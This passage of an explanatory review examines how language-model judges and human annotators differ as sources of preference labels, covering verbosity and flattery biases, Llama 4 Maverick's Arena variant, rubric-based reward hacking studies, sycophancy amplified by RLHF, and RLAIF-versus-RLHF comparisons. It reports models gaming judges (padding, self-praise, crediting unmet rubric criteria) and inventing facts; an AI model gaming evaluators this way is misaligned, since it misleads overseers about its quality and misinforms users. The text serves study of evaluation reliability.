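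The first difficulty is finding the principle, since a single extraction can miss it. On AlpacaEval's original labels, only three of the six constitutions contained a principle that favoured verbose or redundant responses, so it makes sense to run the extraction several times.

Deleting the principle may not be enough either. Without an instruction about length, the judge can fall back on its own preference for longer responses, and a principle that rewards detail could have much the same effect. It would be safer to replace the deleted principle with an explicit instruction, for example that extra length counts only if it helps to answer the question. The developer could then test the judge on pairs that differ only in padding. Setting the weight for verbosity to zero in a regression has the same weakness, because the weights for attributes such as detail and completeness can still favour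 longer responses.

Overlooked errors are harder to remove because they may not produce a suspicious principle. If people chose a detailed response without noticing that it contained a false date, the model that explains their choice might propose a reasonable-looking principle such as "select the response with more specific details". The developer would have to add a principle that puts accuracy before detail, and the judge would still need to find the false date. Tools may help the judge do this. Findeis reports that giving AI annotators web search or code execution often, though not always, improved their performance on difficult tasks.

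Editing the principles so that the judge avoids people's mistakes will also lower its agreement with their labels. If people chose the wrong response in 10% of pairs because they missed a decisive error, a judge that got those pairs right and matched people on the rest would agree with them only 90% of the time, while one that repeated every mistake would score 100%. To tell whether the edit helped, the developer needs some pairs labelled by people who had the time and sources to check the answers.

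## Raising scores by targeting the qualities an evaluator prefers

Knowing which qualities an evaluator rewards can help a developer correct a judge, but it can also help someone raise a model's score without improving the model. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024, using the preferences they had fitted for each judge. They measured win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval and ratings from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench.

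### Telling a model what the judge likes

In the first experiment, four models received a hidden instruction to show either the judge's three most preferred or three least preferred properties for each kind of request. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo judged responses to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and two of the paper's authors judged responses to 80 of them. Each cell gives the win rate with no instruction, with the top three properties and with the bottom three.

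| Model | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judges: two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 42.7% / 55.6% / 39.5% | 13.9% / 13.3% / 8.8% | 35.0% / 38.8% / 32.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 17.1% / 31.6% / 15.1% | 10.3% / 11.0% / 9.9% | 28.8% / 28.8% / 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.7% / 42.5% / 13.0% | 9.2% / 11.9% / 6.1% | 23.8% / 25.0% / 3.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.0% / 81.9% / 52.0% | 50.0% / 50.8% / 22.1% | 50.0% / 50.0% / 35.0% |
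| Average change, top / bottom | +22.0 / −1.0 points | +0.9 / −9.1 | +1.3 / −10.6 |

The 31.9-point gain highlighted in the paper's abstract was GPT-4-Turbo's gain with the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the same model gained 0.8 points, and the two human judges saw no change. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo was easier to sway because it reasons less well. The targeted properties may also help explain the difference. GPT-4-Turbo's top preferences included the absence of severe errors, and telling a model to avoid errors doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

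When GPT-4-Turbo or the two people were the evaluators, it was much easier to lower a score than to raise it. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the reverse was true, and one model's score rose slightly when its responses targeted the three lowest-ranked properties. A low rank doesn't always mean that a property counts against a response. For advice, GPT-4-Turbo's bottom three included harmlessness and the absence of minor errors, probably because these hardly affected its choices.

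GPT-4-Turbo was not hard to manipulate. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, a plain request for detail raised the same model's win rate with a GPT-4-Turbo judge by 14 points, far more than three of the properties the judge most preferred did here.

The human result is also imprecise. With 80 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed. The raters might also have recognised the instructed responses, since they co-wrote the paper. Because the instructions depended on the judge, the raters probably didn't see the same responses as GPT-3.5-Turbo. If so, the table doesn't show how people would have rated the responses that gained 31.9 points.

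On MT-Bench, the top three properties raised ratings by only 0.08 to 0.37 points. The largest change was a fall of 0.59.

### Training a model towards the judge's preferences

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues used DPO to train two early instruction-following models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B. They took the preference labels from each judge's regression on the 29 properties. For each judge, they kept about 4,000 pairs in which the regression gave one response at least a 65% chance of winning. To train against a judge's preferences, they reversed the labels. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training towards the preferences and after training against them.

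| Model and judge | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.41 / 6.15 / 4.46 | 6.5% / 17.3% / 4.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4-Turbo | 3.90 / 4.61 / 2.88 | 3.1% / 4.1% / 2.0% |
| Alpaca-13B, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.46 / 5.60 / 4.50 | 6.2% / 9.2% / 4.5% |
| Alpaca-13B, GPT-4-Turbo | 3.95 / 3.98 / 3.05 | 2.5% / 2.9% / 1.7% |

The abstract gives 0.59 as the largest shift on MT-Bench, but six of the eight shifts in this table are larger, up to 1.02 points. The shifts also show that preferences fitted from a one-line question carry over to benchmarks with quite different prompts.

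It's less clear that the gains count as manipulation. The Alpaca models were weak, and training them towards clarity and accuracy may have made them better. No human annotators rated the trained models' responses, so the experiment can't distinguish real improvement from inflated scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also target people's preferences. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weights model Llama 4 Maverick, and around the same time an experimental version appeared on Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, while the public version ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena added it a few days later.

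Findeis and colleagues ran the public version on prompts that the experimental version had already answered, then compared the two sets of responses. The second column below gives the strength of each trait in the experimental version relative to the public one. The last two columns, based on Arena votes from summer 2024, show how often two responses differed in the trait and, when they did, how often the response with more of it won.

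| The response... | Experimental against public version | Pairs where the trait applied | Win rate when it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 | 96% | 58% |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 | 60% | 57% |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 | 18% | 59% |
| engages more with the user | 0.95 | 34% | 51% |
| uses more personal pronouns | 0.94 | 48% | 49% |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 | 46% | 53% |
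| is more concise | −0.75 | 47% | 40% |

A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version gave the more verbose response in at least 97% of pairs.

Targeting a quality can raise scores more than ordinary votes suggest, as the row for enthusiasm shows. Enthusiasm has a strength of only 0.03 in the 2024 votes because most pairs didn't differ in it. But when they did, the more enthusiastic response won about as often as the more verbose response did in pairs that differed in verbosity. A model that is enthusiastic in nearly every response could gain that advantage on nearly every prompt. The extra pronouns and engagement were associated with almost no advantage in these votes, so they may just be side effects of a chattier style.

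*Sentiment Control*, an analysis by Arena's operators, also suggests that tone mattered. Responses with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the operators warn that this result is observational and that the positive responses may also be better in other ways.

Style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced to adjust the rankings for length and formatting, moved the experimental version from second to fifth. That version also lost places when the operators added tone and emoji to the adjustment. Length and formatting alone therefore don't explain the gap to 32nd place. The two versions may have differed in substance, or voters may have liked something that the adjustment doesn't measure. The gap is also smaller than the ranks suggest, because models' scores often differ only marginally.

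heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta was open about the version being experimental, and that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. But in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed their policies.

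Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a different accusation, that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. None of this shows how Meta tuned the experimental version or whether it used Arena votes to do so.

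### Exploiting rubrics during training

Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so the experiments of 2024 say little about current judges. More recent evidence comes from rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which every training prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met:

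$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the rubric for the bread question gives a weight of 3 to explaining that starch recrystallises faster in the cold and 1 to storage tips. The short response A scores 0.75 and the longer response B scores 1. If B also contained a false claim about mould and another 200 words, it would still score 1.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models.

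| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality judged without the rubric (scale of 1 to 7), medical / science | −2.26 / −1.65 | −0.95 / −0.31 |

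When the policy was trained with the weak judge, most of its apparent gains late in training came from criteria that the judge wrongly marked as met. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as often.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem, as the last row of the table shows. When the panel of three judges used the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge over the original on 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving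 something out.

So whether padding still raises a current judge's scores depends partly on the judge's instructions. Padding didn't raise scores from the judges without rubrics, but they had to rate conciseness and accuracy separately, which probably helped them detect it. A judge that only has to pick the better response might be more lenient. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but no people compared the two models' responses.

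### Planting a known preference

It's usually hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known preference to the reward. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each response normally, and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets.

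In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the habit, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. Learning it took between 68 and 478 training steps and tended to be faster when the habit had accompanied good responses early in training. If this pattern holds more widely, preferences for length or formatting should be especially easy to exploit, since both often accompany good responses. But six runs with one small model are weak evidence, and a bonus of 0.5 may be much larger than a real judge's bias.

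On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. This kind of damage could go undetected on Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge to compare responses. After training on the other dataset, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus, even though it scored lower on following instructions (23.7 compared with 33.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the self-praising model's habits matched the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. After the medical training, however, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score.

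All these policies found the weaknesses through ordinary training, but people can also attack a judge on purpose. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes benchmarks that test rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks.

### Detecting inflated scores

The most direct check is to have people and the judge rate the same set of responses, taken from before and after a change to the model. Wang and colleagues treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bonus for habits the judge favours, and noise. If the judge has always scored too high, the excess is in both versions' scores and cancels out when they are compared. If the judge's score rises much more than people's ratings, the bonus has probably grown.

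Suppose a judge prefers the new version of a model in 70% of 400 pairs, while people prefer it in 52%. The human figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so people show no clear preference for the version that the judge clearly favors.

If the new version makes fewer errors of a kind that people overlook, the judge's score will rise faster than theirs, so a gap doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. The pairs where the judge chose the new version and people chose the old one can help explain the gap. If the new response is longer in nearly all of them but no more accurate, the judge is probably rewarding length.

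There may also be no gap if people like the same habits as the judge. Votes alone couldn't have shown how much of Maverick's score came from its style. Wen and colleagues could tell that the models in their experiments were misleading evaluators only because the correct answers were known independently.

Collecting human ratings throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a stronger language-model judge instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of this "gold" judge, and reduces it by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and the gold judge's scores on new questions rose by up to 7%. But a stronger judge can favor the same qualities as the training judge, and the gap will then understate how inflated the training judge's scores are.

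Some warning signs can be detected without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubrics' criteria. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

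Wang and colleagues instead gave an AI agent the training logs, without the planted bonus, and asked it to find when the exploitation began. The agent's best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that read one training step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, perhaps because a habit such as self-praise is only noticeable when compared with earlier responses. But the comparison covered only runs in which the policy had exploited the judge, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

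## How models trained on human labels and on judge labels behave

Training tends to exaggerate the preferences in the labels. If annotators choose the longer of two responses slightly more often than the shorter, a policy trained on their labels can learn to write long responses almost every time. The size of the difference between human and judge labels therefore poorly predicts how differently policies trained on them will behave. Only a few experiments have trained comparable policies on both kinds of label.

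### How a small lean becomes a strong habit

The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, scaled by $\beta$, is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

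Suppose the responses to a prompt are either long or short but otherwise equally good, and annotators choose the long one with probability $w$. A Bradley–Terry reward model then gives the long response a bonus of $\log(w/(1-w))$, and training multiplies the odds of a long response by $(w/(1-w))^{1/\beta}$. The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) chose for DPO in *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for simulating human feedback.

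| Labels that favour the long response | Long responses after training, if 50% were long before | Long responses after training, if 5% were long before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 52% | 69% | 10% |
| 55% | 88% | 28% |
| 60% | 98% | 75% |

Real training usually has a smaller effect, because developers stop before the policy reaches this optimum and other qualities compete with length. But the calculation suggests that whether annotators prefer a quality more than half the time matters more than how much two annotators differ. In MultiPref, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo both clearly favoured verbose responses, so policies trained on either set of labels should become about equally verbose. Arena users and GPT-4o both chose ethical refusals less than half the time, ignoring ties, so training on either set of labels would remove most of these refusals, even though GPT-4o tolerated them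 much more. The exception would be any kind of request for which GPT-4o prefers a refusal.

People were evenly split on flattery, by contrast, in the edited pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, while the three judges clearly preferred it. By this calculation, training on the human labels would leave the starting model's rate of flattery roughly unchanged, while training on the judges' labels would raise it to close to 100%.

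The same formula explains why random errors in the labels can be fairly harmless. If they halve every difference in reward, the effect is the same as doubling $\beta$, and the developer can undo it by halving the penalty. But with too few labels, the reward model also learns accidental patterns from the errors, and a smaller penalty lets the policy exploit them.

### When training increases agreement with the user

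Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that training makes a trait more common on a given prompt exactly when the trait is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's responses. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether the trait becomes more common.

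For example, suppose a user states a false belief and half of the starting model's responses correct it. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the responses that agree with the user, 99% get a reward of 0 and 1% are so persuasive that they get a reward of 2. Corrections score much higher on average, and with a $\beta$ of 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 28%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, training raises the rate to 99.5%, because the policy learns to give the rare persuasive response.

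Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

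They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation, using best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the experiment doesn't separate reward models trained on human labels from those trained on AI labels. Shapira and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could avoid inheriting people's biases, which seems optimistic given that the three judges favor flattering responses.

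They also conjecture that human labels produce more sycophancy when the labeler also wrote the prompt, because prompt writers are more likely to share the mistaken belief. Arena voters strongly prefer responses that validate their invalid moral claims, which fits this idea. But nobody has compared policies trained on prompt writers' labels with policies trained on other people's labels.

A developer could also correct the reward directly by subtracting a fixed amount whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a deduction of 0.54 points would bring agreement back to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that don't increase sycophancy, the right deduction gives the one closest to the ordinary policy. They didn't train a model this way. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and the policy could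 learn to evade it.

### Google's direct comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from existing datasets by OpenAI and Anthropic. For the AI labels, PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, judged the same pairs of responses. Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of labels and used it to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model.

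Three raters assessed each set of responses, and in at least the detailed check of summaries, raters did not know which policy had produced each summary. The last column gives estimated figures for if the responses were equally long.

| Comparison | Human ratings | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 59% |
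| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless responses from the starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless responses from RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless responses from RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

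On the first two tasks, people liked the RLHF and RLAIF policies about equally. This is fairly strong evidence for RLAIF, because any tastes the human evaluators shared with the human labelers should have helped the RLHF policy. But Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy using a language model's verdicts and a manual check of about a dozen examples, so they may have passed over a version of the RLHF policy that people would have liked better.

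Training on either kind of label made the summaries longer by almost the same amount. The average summary had 132 characters before training, 161 after RLHF and 164 after RLAIF. Length accounts for about half of each policy's advantage over the starting model on this task.

RLAIF's 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret because raters marked each response only as harmless or harmful, and a policy could do well by refusing everything. The human labels for this task came from Anthropic's earlier work, where crowd workers favoured evasive responses, so the RLHF policy probably refused often too. Without refusal rates or helpfulness ratings for the same responses, the lead doesn't show which policy handled these requests better.

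Lee and colleagues noticed that, in its summaries, the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details that the RLAIF policy didn't, such as a claim that the post's author was 20 years old. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or repeated phrases. These differences would be expected if people overlook errors and reward fluency, but a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

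### Why less accurate labels can work as well

The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices on new pairs. Their accuracy was 74.2% for summaries and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for those trained on human labels. But if the AI labels' extra errors were mostly random, training on either set of labels could still have produced similar policies.

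An experiment with a much weaker judge supports this explanation. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position when the two summaries were swapped. Averaging its verdicts over both orders removes much of this error. People still preferred the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels to the starting model 68% of the time. The rate for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels was 71%, which is not significantly higher.

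A more accurate reward model can produce a policy that people like less. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L label the summaries using two prompts, one more detailed than the other. Labels from the simpler prompt agreed with people less often (76.1% compared with 78.0%) but produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% compared with 74.2%). After reinforcement learning, people preferred the policy trained on labels from the more detailed prompt. This is only one comparison between two policies, but it is a reason to evaluate the trained policy instead of relying on its reward model's accuracy.

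Skipping the reward model also worked well. When PaLM 2 XS scored responses from 1 to 10 during training, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the policy trained on its pairwise labels, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues think the reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as the policy changes. If so, direct scoring might also pass on more of the judge's biases, but they didn't test this.

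### Human and simulated labels in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* is less favourable to AI labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example responses, then collected labels on pairs of the fine-tuned model's responses to another 10,000 instructions. They trained one policy on labels from crowd workers, another on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and a third on labels from a simulated crowd of 13 annotators. They created the simulated crowd by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, and reversed a random quarter of its labels to imitate human inconsistency.

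Crowd workers then compared each policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Labels used for training | Wins against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated crowd, a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |

Such a figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap between the human and GPT-4 labels is barely statistically significant. The crowd workers who evaluated the policies also seem to have come from the same small pool as those who labelled the training pairs, which would have given the policy trained on human labels an advantage, since it had learned its evaluators' preferences.

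The measured benefit of training on the simulated annotators' labels can depend on who evaluates the model. When the simulated annotators were also the evaluators, training on their labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people evaluated the best policy trained this way, it did no better than the starting model.

The format in which annotators express a preference can also affect how trained models compare. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), separate ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct choice between them 60% of the time, for both people and AI. Whether the labels were ratings or rankings had a large effect on how the trained models performed in evaluation. A judge might therefore favour a policy partly because it was trained on labels in the same format the judge uses.

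### Noise and over-optimisation

AlpacaFarm also tracked win rates as optimisation became stronger. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Labels from the simulated crowd produced the same pattern. When the single GPT-4 prompt was used for both labelling and evaluation, the win rate kept rising.

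The GPT-4 labels may still not have been safe to optimise against for longer. If the policy was exploiting a preference that GPT-4 has and people don't, GPT-4 would have rewarded it again as the evaluator. Dubois, Li and colleagues warn that this setup can give a false impression of how long training can continue.

Random errors seem to be part of the explanation. Without the reversed labels, the simulated crowd caused no visible over-optimisation either, but reversing some of the single GPT-4 prompt's labels did. It appeared when 25% of the labels were wrong but not when 17.5% were, so random errors may do little harm up to a point and then become a serious problem, at least with only 10,000 pairs.

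But noise can't explain the whole ranking. A single crowd worker disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, while GPT-4 disagreed with its own majority only about 10% of the time. People still liked the policy trained on human labels best, so those labels probably contained information about people's preferences that GPT-4's more consistent labels lacked.

### Longer answers and invented history

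In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64% of the time. But after 80 steps of training, the average response had grown from 278 characters to 624 with human labels and 863 with simulated ones.

This looks as if a small difference was amplified, but the two runs also had different penalties for moving away from the starting model. Dubois, Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.02 for the human labels and 0.002 for the simulated ones. The weaker penalty alone could have made responses longer in the policy trained on simulated labels. People also preferred responses with lists more strongly than the simulated annotators did (69% compared with 63%), but the paper doesn't report how often each policy wrote lists.

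The longer answers weren't always accurate. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model gave a single vague sentence about the German people. The policy trained on human labels gave a short history in which Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor. The policy trained on simulated labels claimed that Celtic tribes founded Berlin in the first century BC and that the Romans later named it "Berlinium". Both policies learned to sound more informative while making things up. Nobody counted the errors, and one example can't show which kind of label was worse.

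### Learning from a judge's labels or from its answers

A policy trained on a strong judge's labels may improve mainly because its earlier fine-tuning used a weaker model's responses, rather than because of the preferences in the labels. Many early RLAIF projects fine-tuned a model on responses from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on labels from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the second step was only making up for the weaker teacher in the first.

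One study trained several open models on the same set of prompts. For RLAIF, it fine-tuned the models on a teacher model's responses to 10% of the prompts and used the other 90% for DPO on the judge's labels. For comparison, it fine-tuned other copies on a teacher model's responses to all of the prompts, with no preference labels.

When the fine-tuning responses came from GPT-3.5, adding preference feedback from GPT-4 or Claude usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's or Claude's own responses did as well or better. When the same strong model supplied both the responses and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

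One possible explanation is that a judge can only choose among the responses it sees. In a simulation by Sharma, Keh and colleagues, the teacher's responses were around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's were around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but it rarely produced a response as good as the teacher's, so it still did worse than a student that copied the teacher.

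This result is harder to interpret because the judge that supplied the labels was also the evaluator, with the same prompt. The researchers expected this to favor the policy trained on its labels. But preference leakage seems to be much stronger when a student model is trained on a judge's responses than when it is trained only on the judge's labels, so some of the success of fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses may have come from GPT-4's bias toward familiar text.

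The study trained no policy on human labels, so it can't show whether they would have added more. Sharma, Keh and colleagues think they might, because people can recognise a detailed, well-informed answer more easily than they can write one. A model fine-tuned on human-written responses therefore has more room to improve when trained on human preferences.

### What is missing for current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Google's comparison using current policies and judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review from April, still cites Lee and colleagues' results as its evidence that RLAIF can match RLHF. Those results come from three fairly simple tasks, using a judge and policy that developers replaced long ago.

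Newer experiments often use no human judgments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard for both training smaller judges and evaluating the policies trained with them. This shows how well a small judge can stand in for a larger one, but not whether people would like the results. In early trials, the policies tended to produce responses designed to get high scores from the judge, so the researchers had to add safeguards to the judge's prompt.

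*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is the closest recent comparison, but its labels come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, instead of from a prompted judge. When policies were trained with IPO, a method related to DPO, people preferred the one trained on the probe's labels over the one trained on 50,000 original HH-RLHF labels 76.2% of the time. With DPO, the policy trained on the original labels did better.

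The same two sets of labels led to opposite results under different training methods. The paper attributes this to DPO's greater sensitivity to label errors. The result is weak evidence about RLAIF with a current model, because the human evaluation was small and a probe trained to extend existing preference labels to new pairs, unlike a judge, has no preferences of its own.

None of these direct comparisons measured sycophancy or how often the policies refused, although people and judges differ on both. The evidence on those traits comes from labels, reward models, or policies trained on only one kind of label. For current models, we can therefore predict how the two kinds of policy would differ, but no published experiment tests those predictions.

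### Mixing human and judge labels

A developer can use human labels for some pairs and AI labels for others, but simply combining the two sets may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and people liked the two policies equally in a direct comparison.

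Mixing human and judge labels at random also does little to remove a judge's bias. Suppose people choose a flattering response 50% of the time and a judge chooses it 80% of the time. If people label half of the pairs, the flattering response gets 65% of all labels. By the formula above, training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 then raises the share of flattering responses from 50% to 99.8%. Even if people label 90% of the pairs, the share rises to 77%.

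Sending people the pairs where the judge's bias matters would be more effective. If only 400 of 10,000 prompts express an opinion that a response could flatter, people could label all 400 and the judge could label the rest. People would then do only 4% of the labelling, and the judge would no longer influence flattery, provided the reward model learns to treat those prompts differently.

Miranda and colleagues, who introduced MultiPref in 2024, developed a way to find such pairs without knowing the judge's biases in advance. They trained reward models on many different mixtures of human and AI labels and measured how well each one did on a benchmark. They then trained a second model to predict the benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that people had labelled. For a new dataset, a routing algorithm uses these predictions to decide which pairs to send to people. Reward models trained on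 the chosen mixtures outperformed those trained on only human or only AI labels. Prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

The method depends on the benchmark used to train the predictor. If that benchmark rewards long or agreeable responses, the algorithm will send people the pairs where human labels increase that reward. A higher-scoring reward model also doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the experiment with two PaLM 2 L prompts showed.

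Human labels can also guide the judge on pairs that people never see. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its model judges nearly the same written guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples from a gold-standard set. For some of the harder tasks, the judges can also search the web. The 2026 review describes new work proving that, under certain conditions, human preferences can be recovered by combining many biased AI labels with a small number of high-quality human ones.

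All of these methods treat the human label as the better one. When the choice between two responses depends on spotting a false date, a judge with web search may be more reliable than a crowd worker with three minutes, and sending the pair to the worker would then make the label worse.
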